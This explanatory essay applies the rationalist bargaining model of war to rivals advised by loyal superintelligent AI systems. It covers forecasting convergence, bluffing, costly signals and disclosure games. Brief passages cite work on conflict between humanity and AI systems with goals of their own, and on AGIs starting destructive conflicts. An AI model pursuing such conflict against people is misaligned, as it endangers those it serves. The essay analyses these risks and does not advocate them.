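# Bargaining and conflict between rivals who each have aligned AI advisors

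## Why do rivals fight when a deal would cost both less?

The bargaining model of war, a theory in political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states, or two factions inside one state, want the same thing, such as a province, a trade route, or control of a government. Fighting over it kills people and destroys wealth, and at the end the two sides still divide the prize somehow. If they had agreed on that division beforehand, they could have avoided these losses. Theorists who use the model therefore try to explain why the rivals did not settle, not just what they wanted.

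James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its modern form. Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025) reports that the theory has since displaced the older view in widely used textbooks. The older view explained a war by finding a motive for it, such as territory, status or fear of a rising neighbour. Motives like these are common, but most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a motive may be necessary for war but cannot be the whole explanation.

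Suppose two rivals each had a faithful AI advisor that was much better than any human at strategy and forecasting. There would still be a deal that both prefer to war, but would the rivals now reach it?

### The bargaining range

Fearon asked why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Two possible explanations are that leaders are irrational, or that they enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon did not deny either explanation, but he focused on how rational leaders who count all the costs could still end up fighting.

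In his model, states A and B dispute a prize, and x is the share that goes to A, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. If both states are neutral toward risk, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A prefers peace whenever its share x is larger than p − a. B keeps 1 − x and prefers peace whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − b, that is, whenever x is smaller than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever x is between p − a and p + b, an interval called the bargaining range. As long as fighting costs each side something, the range is never empty, because it contains x = p, the division that matches the odds.

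Suppose A and B are rivals for a prize worth 100, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 10. On average, fighting gives A 60 minus 10, or 50, and B 40 minus 10, or 30. B will therefore let A have up to 70, and any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. A split of 60 to 40, for example, leaves each side 10 better off than fighting would.

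The range shifts or widens with other numbers. The last row below is from Fearon, whose example has two players with equal chances of winning who can go to war over $100 at a cost of $20 each.

| Case | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, costs 10 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| A stronger: p = 0.8, costs 10 and 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| A minds war less: p = 0.6, costs 2 and 10 | 58 | 30 | 58 to 70 |
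| Fearon's example: p = 0.5, costs 20 and 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |

When A becomes stronger, the whole range shifts in A's favour but stays the same width. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement, not the probability of war. This holds even if A is certain to win, because B would do better to hand over the whole prize than to lose it in a war and pay for the war too.

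Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what a side could gain, so a cost of 10 means a tenth of what the whole prize is worth to that side. If a side comes to care more about the prize, its cost of war falls by this measure, even if it expects the same casualties. Higher stakes therefore shrink the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, but do not eliminate it.

In this model, contrary to a common intuition, one side can prefer war to the status quo and both sides can still do better with a deal. Suppose that A holds only 40 of the 100 today. A would rather fight than accept that, since war is worth 50 to it. But B, which now has 60 and expects 30 from a war, would rather give up another 10 or 20 than fight. A's dissatisfaction is therefore by itself a reason to move the border rather than to fight. In the simplest version of Fearon's game, where A makes a single demand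 and both sides know all the numbers, A demands 70, B is just willing to accept, and nobody fights.

### Assumptions behind the result

Fearon treats each state as a unitary actor, which decides, gains and loses as a single person would. He noted in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. He also assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. This assumption fails if a party enjoys fighting or values its rival's losses for their own sake, but most writers on the subject consider such parties unusual.

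The rivals are also assumed not to favor gambles. Given the choice between a sure half of the prize and an even chance of all or nothing, they prefer the sure half or are indifferent. Dislike of risk widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and if both sides dislike risk, that range exists even when war has no costs. Fearon doubted that many leaders have preferred the gamble, and named Hitler as a possible exception.

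The rivals may estimate p differently, but if they are rational, they know that only one value can be right. They therefore know that there is a range of deals both would prefer to fighting, even if they don't know where that range is. The prize must also be divisible enough for some feasible split to fall within the range.

Finally, no higher authority can hold the rivals to an agreement. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, and earlier writers often cited it as a cause of war in its own right. Fearon objected that being free to use force does not explain why anyone would choose such a wasteful option. Without an enforcer, there are still deals that both rivals prefer to fighting, but those deals may not last.

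### Three obstacles to a deal

Fearon proposed three explanations for why rational states might still miss a deal that both would prefer.

One reason is that rivals have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve (how much loss they will bear before they concede) that the rival does not. Each can gain by exaggerating or concealing these things, so talk alone may not reveal which deals both sides would prefer to fighting.

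Another reason rivals fight is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and both know this. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise. States face the same problem when power shifts, because a side that expects to grow stronger cannot easily bind itself to today's terms.

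The last reason is an indivisible stake, a prize that loses its value to the parties if they split it. If only a few outcomes are possible, there may be none that both parties prefer to fighting.

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle lead to war, but he found this third explanation less compelling than the other two. Most disputes have many parts, and rivals can usually trade a concession for money or something else. When they fail to, he suspected that domestic politics was more to blame than the prize itself. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won acceptance for the arrangement at home. By the end of the article, Fearon counted "essentially two mechanisms",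 private information and commitment problems.

He also conceded that because states always have secrets and always live under anarchy, neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. The explanation has to come from things that vary from case to case, such as the size of an expected shift in power compared with the cost of fighting. The model is therefore a better guide to what can block a deal than to how often deals fail.

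### What an aligned advisor is

An aligned advisor is an AI system that honestly tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the leader, government or faction the advisor serves. Alignment implies nothing about the advisor's attitude to the rival, so an advisor can help its principal win a province by bluff or by force and still be perfectly aligned. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and forecasting. We assume here that every advisor is loyal, although present alignment methods are imperfect.

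When both advisors are aligned, the quarrel is between the human principals, and neither AI has a stake of its own. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. He expects deals to fail in that conflict partly because humans find AI capabilities hard to measure, and partly because those capabilities may grow in sudden jumps.

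Advising is also different from deciding. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes growing interest in using AI for analysis, planning and decision support in diplomatic and military settings, with little public testing of how well it does. Pozniak and Sania propose breaking foreign-policy work into bounded tasks that people can evaluate one at a time, and leaving humans to combine the results. Under this arrangement, an AI might estimate the odds of a war or draft a treaty, but a leader would still choose what to do.

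The distinction between advising and acting matters for each of Fearon's obstacles to a deal. A leader can ignore an advisor's good forecast or break a promise that the advisor recommended in good faith, so a rival who trusts the advisor completely must still decide whether to trust the leader. An AI that commands weapons or enforces a treaty is in a different position, and claims about what AI could do for peace often depend on which of these roles it has.

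The phrase "what its principal wants" is a simplification. Pozniak and Sania point out that foreign-policy actors may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival at once, and rarely weigh these on a single scale. An advisor may serve such a principal faithfully and still find that the principal has no settled view of which deals are acceptable.

### Would they always find the deal?

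Fearon's rational leaders see that war destroys value both sides could have kept, and they sometimes fight anyway. One view is that rivals with aligned AI advisors would always find a deal, because a superintelligence would see this loss, and an advisor that let its principal walk into it would be less able or less loyal than the definition requires. But seeing the loss isn't enough to prevent war, so a stronger version of the argument has to explain how AI would overcome the obstacles to a deal.

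The title of *freeing thucydides*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. The essay, which its author calls speculative, accepts Fearon's diagnosis and concludes that rivals lack an enforcer that can detect and punish cheating, and that can safely receive and verify each side's secrets. Inside a country, the state does this job. States have occasionally built an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they federated, but rival powers have never trusted a global institution with the force needed to bind them.

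The author argues that AI systems might earn that trust because an AI controlling weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. The rivals' AIs could jointly train a successor, or inspect each other's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The result would only have to be better than the alternative, which might be a war now or hopeless military inferiority within months. Leaders would come to accept the arrangement because they would already rely on the AIs that proposed it to run their armies and economies.

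The author guesses, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct such deals, and grants that faster change makes commitment problems worse even as it raises the pressure to negotiate. One reader replied that rising stakes might have the opposite effect, and that each side's fear of losing could become intolerable before any agreement was ready. Much of the argument also concerns AI systems that hold weapons and enforce rules, which are no longer advisors. The principals would have to decide to hand over that power, and they would be bargaining without an enforcer until the new one was in place.

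The opposing view is that AI advisors who loyally serve rival sides don't remove the obstacles to a deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so "general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default." For example, a commander hides an army's weakness because doing so gives an advantage, and a more capable, loyal advisor will notice that advantage and point it out.

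In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's problems of information and commitment to AGIs, meaning AI systems with broad general intelligence. He adds a third problem, miscoordination, in which both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands. He suggests that capable AIs might ease the first two problems by letting a rival inspect copies of themselves, or by building a successor whose goal is to keep a treaty. But AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build these safeguards. Clifton also allows that some of the difficulty may never go away, because working out a very complex AI's willingness to fight may take too much computation, or its disclosures may be too hard for a rival to verify. Clifton's AGIs bargain on their own behalf, but aligned advisors would inherit the same difficulties from principals whose interests conflict.

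*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some formal support. It constructs games in which an informed AI shares its side's objective but still leaves that side worse off, because the opponent knows about the AI and responds to it. In one game, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who cannot tell which must choose how hard to attack. The table shows what each side receives.

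| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Stay home | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker can expect 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying home, so it makes the minor attack and the defender gets 2. Suppose instead that the defender has an AI that knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, the attacker will stay home, and the defender will get 3. But the attacker can then infer weakness from silence, so a weak defender suffers the major attack and gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI cannot prevent this by always keeping quiet,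 because it would have reason to speak whenever the defender is strong, and the attacker knows that.

The example refutes the idea that a loyal and well-informed advisor can never hurt its own side, but it does not show how common such games are. Only one side has an AI, and the rules allow no negotiation. If the weak defender could pay the attacker 2 to limit itself to a minor attack, the defender would end with 0 instead of −10 and the attacker with 4 instead of 3, so both would prefer that deal. Mattsson and colleagues also note that an AI able to commit in advance to staying silent would restore the original outcome.

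Both camps accept Fearon's argument that a deal could leave both rivals better off than war, but they disagree about what AI would change. Fearon derived an obstacle to such deals that exists even when leaders reason without error, so greater intelligence alone cannot remove it. On this point the sceptics seem to be right. But real leaders do make errors, and Lake and Wan describe doubts about leaders' rationality as the major challenge to the theory, so good advice might prevent some wars that perfectly rational leaders would never have fought. AI might also let rivals check claims that no inspector could check before, or make binding promises. The optimists' case requires that these new tools exist, and that rivals who benefit from secrecy, or from being free to break their word, agree to use them.

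## Would rival AI advisors agree on who would win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually start when two rivals disagree about their relative strength. Theorists call this mutual optimism. Both sides expect to do well in a war, but they cannot both be right. Each then demands more than the other will give. If AI advisors could forecast the outcomes of wars much better than people can, and gave both leaders the same forecast, this cause of war might disappear.

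### How far apart can the forecasts be?

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and that a war would cost each of them 10. This time, A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 40%. A expects war to yield 70 minus 10, so it will accept no less than 60. B expects war to yield 60 minus 10, so it will keep at least 50 and give A at most 50. No division satisfies both, although both know that fighting would destroy 20.

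Each side works out its limit as before, but from its own estimate of the odds. The bargaining range therefore disappears only if the gap between the two estimates is larger than the two costs combined.

| A's chance, as A sees it | A's chance, as B sees it | Cost to each side | A needs at least | B gives at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 60% | 40% | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 55% | 45% | 10 | 45 | 55 |
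| 70% | 40% | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 55% | 45% | 2 | 53 | 47 |

Advisors therefore don't have to agree exactly on each side's chance of winning. A deal can still be possible when their estimates differ widely, if war would ruin both sides. But if war would do little damage, a difference of a few percentage points is enough to rule out a deal.

A smaller gap can still lead to war, because a side that is unsure of its rival's strength may gamble on a low offer. Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. In their model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose B makes it and thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. B's average estimate of A's chance of winning is 55%. If A is strong, the two sides' estimates are only 15 points apart, and both sides would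 prefer any share for A between 60 and 65 to war.

If B offers 60, A will accept whether strong or weak, and B will keep 40. If B offers 30, a weak A will accept and B will keep 70, while a strong A will fight and leave B with 20 on average. When A is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth an average of 45 to B, so B makes it, and half the time the result is a war. B would make the safe offer only if it thought A was more than 60% likely to be strong. To prevent this war, B's advisor would have to find out whether A is strong or weak, because B would still make the low offer if it only knew the odds.

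### Shulman's argument for convergence

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with opposed interests could get the same answers from AI systems they had built separately. Each party would train a model, or take an existing one, and reward it for accurate predictions. The party would then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to distinguish what the model treats as true from what would please its owner. Shulman expects that if people of every country, party and religion did this, "their AIs will all give the same answer."

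He compares this to science, where scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree on plate tectonics and on when the dinosaurs lived. Most of his examples are domestic political disputes, though he also expects AI to help with foreign affairs and with working out other leaders' intentions. Applied to rival states, the argument would be that each leader could trust an advisor built at home and still get the same estimate of who would win.

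Shulman also described a difficulty in training such forecasters: "we have only one history." A model can learn from the careers of a million workers because each career is mostly independent of the others, but large events are related. A model trained on whether there was a recession in 2008 also learns something about unemployment and health in that period, so its designers can no longer use those outcomes as an independent test. He thought designers could manage the problem by training a model on older data and good methods of reasoning, then checking it against later events.

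Wars between great powers are a hard case for this approach because there have been few of them, and none in which both sides had superintelligent advisors. Two well-trained systems might extrapolate differently from the same short record, and nobody could tell which was right until the war had been fought.

### How well AI forecasts in 2026

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as good as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of them for comparison with the ten best bots (*FutureEval Spring Results*). The professionals' lead over the top bots fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, and then to 0.26 that summer, a difference well within chance (p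 = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Some forecasting contests include questions about war. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Metaculus Cup whose questions included whether the United States would attack Iran. Humans took the first two places and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

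ForecastBench, a test that draws some of its questions from a database of armed conflicts, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with human forecasts from 2024. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

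These results are less relevant to predicting who would win a war. A leader deciding whether to fight needs a conditional forecast of what would happen if they attacked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI. It is hard to train AI to make such forecasts and to check them, because most of the wars advisors would be asked about never happen. Testing a model on past wars can also mislead, since its training data may include how they ended. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this kind of leak as a reason to distrust several papers that claimed AI had beaten top forecasters on past questions.

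The contests also give everyone much the same public evidence. On part of ForecastBench, forecasters even see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten that price by August 2026. Rival advisors would have no such shared estimate of a war that depended on secret weapons and plans.

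### A common method and different evidence

Shulman's scientists agree partly because they can all examine the same rocks and fossils, but armies keep their best evidence secret. Suppose A and B use identical copies of an excellent model, which gives A a 55% chance of winning based on public information. A also tells its copy that it has a working missile defence, and the copy raises its estimate to 70%. B doesn't know about the missile defence, but it tells its own copy that it can disable much of A's air force with a cyberattack, and that copy lowers its estimate to 40%.

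Neither copy has made a mistake. The political economist Donald Wittman wrote in 1979 that rivals' estimates can differ because they are "based on different sources of information". Better forecasting removes the disagreement that comes from poor reasoning or wishful thinking, but not the disagreement that comes from having different information. A superintelligent advisor might also work out some of the rival's secrets from purchases, troop movements and other public traces, which would reduce the disagreement further, but secrets that leave no trace would remain.

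### Can each advisor learn from the other's confidence?

A's advisor can also treat B's own willingness to fight as evidence. If B has an equally good advisor, that willingness suggests that B knows something A doesn't. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that rational rivals who reason this way cannot go to war out of mutual optimism.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower number loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or loses anything. A naive player would agree to play with a 4 or higher. But if Bob does that, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or higher. Bob can reason the same way, which then rules out playing with a 5. Two players who agree only with a 6 would always tie and lose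 the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that the rivals started with the same beliefs before either learned any secrets, that war costs more than settling, and that both know when a war is about to happen. They also assume that either side can avoid war by choosing a settlement, on terms that threats cannot change. Across all the cases in which the two would fight, their true chances of winning add up to 100%, and so do their shares of the settlement. Since fighting is costly, it can't be better than settling for both rivals, so at least one will back out.

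If real crises worked this way, two good advisors could prevent wars of mutual optimism without sharing any secrets. Each would lower its estimate of its own side's chances of winning when it saw that the other side was ready to fight.

Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption that either side can choose peace, because it lets a state impose a settlement on a rival that would rather fight. They alter their model so that the side making offers can always reopen talks after a refusal. War then never happens, but the satisfied side never concedes anything, and its rival is stuck with a share worth less than war, when in reality it could attack. They conclude that mutual optimism can cause war between rational states, through gambles like B's low offer or through risky acts meant to prove strength.

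Fey and Ramsay's reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), is partly about definitions. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, only one side has private information, and the other side's "optimism" is a belief that its low offer will succeed. Fey and Ramsay would reserve the term for cases where the two sides' estimates leave no division that both would accept, like the 70% and 40% above. They also drop the assumption that either side can secure peace on its own, and find that war and mutual optimism can then each occur without the other. They compare war to a light that either of two office-mates can switch on, so finding both of them in a lit office doesn't show that both were needed to turn it on.

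*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example in which two states can keep an even split of a prize or fight for all of it, with a small loss from fighting. Each may have secretly acquired a new offensive weapon or a defence against that weapon, but not both. A state with the weapon beats a rival with neither 90% of the time, but beats a rival with the defence only 30% of the time. In every other match-up, the two sides are equally likely to win.

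A state with only the defence puts its chance of winning at about 57% on its own information, so two such states would both be optimistic. They stay at peace because each reasons that a rival with the weapon would already have attacked, and that its chances against any other rival are even. A state with the weapon does attack, even if its rival has neither the weapon nor the defence and puts its own chance of winning at only 37%. In a second example, war can break out even though both sides think, on their own information, that they would do better to settle. Each infers that a rival that isn't attacking must be vulnerable, which makes attacking look worthwhile. The same game also has a peaceful outcome.

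The dispute matters for AI advisors because it decides whether good reasoning could substitute for shared evidence. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 result suggests it could, but only when each side can reliably stop the war by settling. Slantchev and Tarar seem right that this condition is unrealistic, and Fey and Ramsay themselves describe it as a device for isolating one cause of war. If either side can attack, hidden strength can still lead to war even when both sides reason perfectly.

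A rival's willingness to fight may also be hard to interpret because a state with high resolve may fight even if it expects to lose, as Debs (2020) argues in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but preferred war anyway, so their decision did not show that they had good news about the military balance. Leaders also have reasons to predict a quick victory in public whatever they believe, since it motivates troops and protects their honour. An advisor would have to separate a rival's strength from its determination before it could learn much from a threat to fight.

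### Simulating the war instead

If the advisors still disagree, the rivals might find out who would win without fighting a full war. One proposal is that they agree beforehand to accept the result of either a detailed simulation of the war or a real war over a small part of what they own. Both sides would avoid most of the damage.

Suppose that A really has a 60% chance of winning, and the rivals agree that the winner of a single simulated war takes the whole prize. If B loses the simulation, it still has its army, and a real war is still worth 30 to it, so it has a reason to break the agreement. It would be safer to use the simulation to calculate the odds and divide the prize to match them.

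Either version needs accurate information about both armies. Critics of the proposal argue that if rivals know too little about each other to avoid fighting, they may also know too little to agree to exchange information. In the earlier example, A would have to reveal its missile defence, which would change the odds because B could then look for a way around it. Defenders suggest that B could commit in advance to giving A a larger share if a check confirmed A's advantage. But A would need to be sure that B would keep this promise, and merely learning that A had a secret advantage would help B prepare for it.

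A neutral arbiter might see both sides' secrets and hold enough of their resources to prevent cheating, but setting one up would be as hard as creating the enforcer that *freeing thucydides* proposes. A miniature war requires less disclosure, but each side could hold back its best weapons, and success in a small war might not predict success in a large one. Simulation looks most useful for rivals who already share most of the relevant facts but disagree about what follows from them.

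### Why states would try to stay unpredictable

Better forecasting also gives states more reason to hide things. A government whose rival can predict its moves can't surprise that rival, and loses any bargaining advantage that came from the rival's uncertainty. It may respond with secret programmes, hidden budgets or plans that it changes at random. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), modelled states that start with no private information about their military strength, and found that they may create it by arming unpredictably and keeping the result secret.

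Secrecy, rather than randomness alone, causes the two advisors to disagree about who would win. If B will choose between two war plans by tossing a coin when the war starts, both advisors can take the coin into account and agree on the odds. If B has already tossed it and hidden the result from A, only B's advisor knows which plan B will use, so the two advisors may give different odds.

Sticher is more hopeful. In *War and peace in the age of AI*, she argues that despite the current concern about AI and disinformation, decision-makers will end up with better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions, and that this will change relations now shaped by uncertainty. The history of spy satellites offers some support. In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in military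 disputes with high casualties.

However, satellites are good at finding tanks and ships but reveal little about a planned cyberattack. Whether AI has the same effect will depend on whether advisors uncover secrets faster than states can create new ones. A great power might learn a lot about a weaker rival that can't adapt quickly, but two great powers with equally good advisors could keep changing what they hide, so the risk of war between them might not fall much.

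## Would loyal advisors still hide strength and bluff?

Each side's resolve is also secret, and better forecasts of the fighting would not reveal it. Two advisors could agree exactly on who would win a war without either knowing how resolute the other's principal was.

Suppose B's leader privately expects the public to turn against a war within weeks. A faithful advisor will tell the leader so, but it may then recommend that B call up reserves and talk of a long struggle, because a rival that expects stiff resistance will probably ask for less. The advisor is still aligned in the sense used here, which requires only that it be honest with its own principal. According to Fearon, states exaggerate their strength or resolve to win concessions and deter challenges, and they hide them to protect a surprise attack or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

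### A gamble on the rival's resolve

A and B again dispute a prize worth 100. Both advisors correctly put A's chance of winning a war at 60%. War would cost A 10, so its expected value to A is 50. It would cost B either 10 or 40, and only B knows which.

If B's cost is 10, war is worth 30 to B, and B will let A have up to 70. If B's cost is 40, war is worth nothing to B, and B will give up the whole prize rather than fight. A can therefore demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 100, which B will accept only if its cost is high. If B rejects the demand, they fight.

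Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B's cost is high. Demanding 100 gives A an average of 100q + 50(1 − q), or 50 + 50q. This is more than 70 whenever q is above 0.4, and A's advisor will then recommend the larger demand despite the risk of war.

| A's estimate that B's cost is high | A's average from demanding 70 | A's average from demanding 100 | Chance of war if A chooses the better demand |
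|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 35% | 70 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 45% | 70 | 72.5 | 55% |
| 50% | 70 | 75 | 50% |
| 80% | 70 | 90 | 20% |

This is the same risk-return trade-off that led B to make a low offer when it didn't know A's strength, but here both sides agree on the odds. Fearon used a model of this kind to argue that uncertainty about a rival's costs is enough to lead to a fight, contrary to Blainey's view that rivals must first disagree about their relative strength.

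The table also shows that a little more information can make war more likely. If A's advisor finds evidence that raises its estimate of the chance that B's cost of war is high from 35% to 45%, A switches from a demand that B would certainly accept to a larger one that B will probably reject. The larger demand is safe only if A is nearly certain that B's cost is high. If war would cost A 40 instead of 10, A would take the gamble only if it thought the chance that B's cost was high exceeded 62.5%.

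### Why an advisor's assurances carry no information

B's advisor could tell A that B's cost is low and that A should demand no more than 70. If A believed this, a high-cost B could have its advisor send the same message and keep 30 instead of nothing. B would therefore send the message whether its cost was low or high, and A would learn nothing from it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody.

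Greater intelligence does not solve this problem. A superintelligent advisor could support a true assurance with detailed evidence, but it might do the same for a false one. A knows the advisor is loyal to B and should doubt it for that reason. Fearon shows that in his model such announcements leave A's demand and the risk of war unchanged, unless A chooses among demands at random. He allows that announcements can matter between rivals who deal with each other so often that a reputation for honesty is worth protecting.

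The crisis of July 1914 illustrates the problem. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly he supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

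### Signals that cost something

An act can reveal a side's resolve if a side without resolve would not do the same. States try to show resolve by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad, or making public threats that would embarrass their leaders at home if they backed down. However, an act does not reveal resolve just because it is expensive or politically risky.

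Suppose A and B split the gains from peace evenly once A knows B's cost of fighting. A low-cost B then keeps 40, and a high-cost B keeps 25. If B tried to prove its resolve by wasting money, a low-cost B would pay at most 10, because it can get 30 by fighting. A high-cost B would pay up to 15 to pass as a low-cost one. Wasting money therefore can't prove resolve, because a high-cost B would match any amount a low-cost B was willing to pay.

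Taking a risk works better. Suppose B mobilises its army, which creates a 40% chance of a war that neither side chose. A low-cost B gets 40 if peace holds and 30 if it doesn't, an average of 36, which is better than fighting. A high-cost B that bluffs gets 40 or nothing, an average of 24, so it does better to admit its weakness and take 25. The mobilisation is convincing only because the risk of war is high enough to deter this bluff. If the chance of war were 10%, a high-cost B would average 36 by bluffing, so it would mobilise too and A would learn nothing.

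Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove a general version of this point for any bargaining procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight, and in which only the costs of war are secret. More resolute states do better than less resolute ones only if the procedure carries some risk of war. If war never happened, irresolute states could imitate resolute ones without penalty. Advisors might find signals that are less wasteful than mobilising an army, but unless they can prove what they know, any signal that rewards resolve will carry some risk of war.

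A state may even fight to send a signal. Fearon's example is a small nation, such as Finland or Chechnya, that fights a losing war against a larger one to show that it is hard to subdue. A loyal advisor might recommend such a war if it expected the resulting reputation to prevent worse demands later.

### Does silence give the weak away?

Proof would change this, because a bluffing side cannot prove a false claim. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that the ability to prove claims can be enough to bring out all the hidden information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument using firms that can disclose how well they are doing. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that a silent firm does not have the best news, so the firm with the next best news discloses too, and so on until every firm has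 either disclosed its news or stayed silent and let the audience infer it. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose B's cost is 10, 20, 30 or 40, and B can open its records to prove which. If its cost is 10, B opens them, because A would otherwise assume a higher cost. Silence would then mean a cost of at least 20, so B also opens its records if its cost is 20. The same reasoning applies at 30, so a silent B must have a cost of 40. A therefore learns B's cost in every case and has no need to gamble. This unravelling also harmed the weak defender in the game by Mattsson and colleagues, where the attacker inferred weakness from the AI's silence.

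The argument depends on several conditions that rival states may not meet. B has to gain by speaking, and in the original example it doesn't. If A makes a single demand, a low-cost B that proves its cost faces a demand of 70 and keeps 30, which is what it would get from a war. B must also have proof. Inspectors can count missiles, but no document establishes how many deaths a leader would accept. If A is unsure whether B can prove anything, it cannot tell a weak rival from one that merely lacks proof. Disclosure may also be expensive, or B may not know which facts would make A more cautious.

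Other failures come from the audience's poor reasoning, which good advisors could correct. Brendel reviewed studies of sellers who can disclose the quality of their goods and found that buyers systematically fail to treat silence as bad news, especially in complicated markets. Sellers mostly act rationally and take advantage of this. A superintelligent advisor would notice what a rival's silence implied, so states might find it harder to hide weakness by saying nothing.

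### Secrets that lose their value

Revealing a secret can help a state in negotiations, but the secret would then no longer help it in a war. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. They had repeatedly offered a compromise, but Russia refused because it did not think Japan would dare to attack.

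Fearon argues that Japan could not correct this mistake because Russia would not have believed a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and because explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. AI might give states a way to prove such claims, but it would still be unsafe to show an enemy the plan of attack.

A similar difficulty arises when the same inspection would reveal both strength and weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from Slantchev and Tarar. One country doesn't know whether its rival's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is the rival's weak point. It would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack unless it learns the location.

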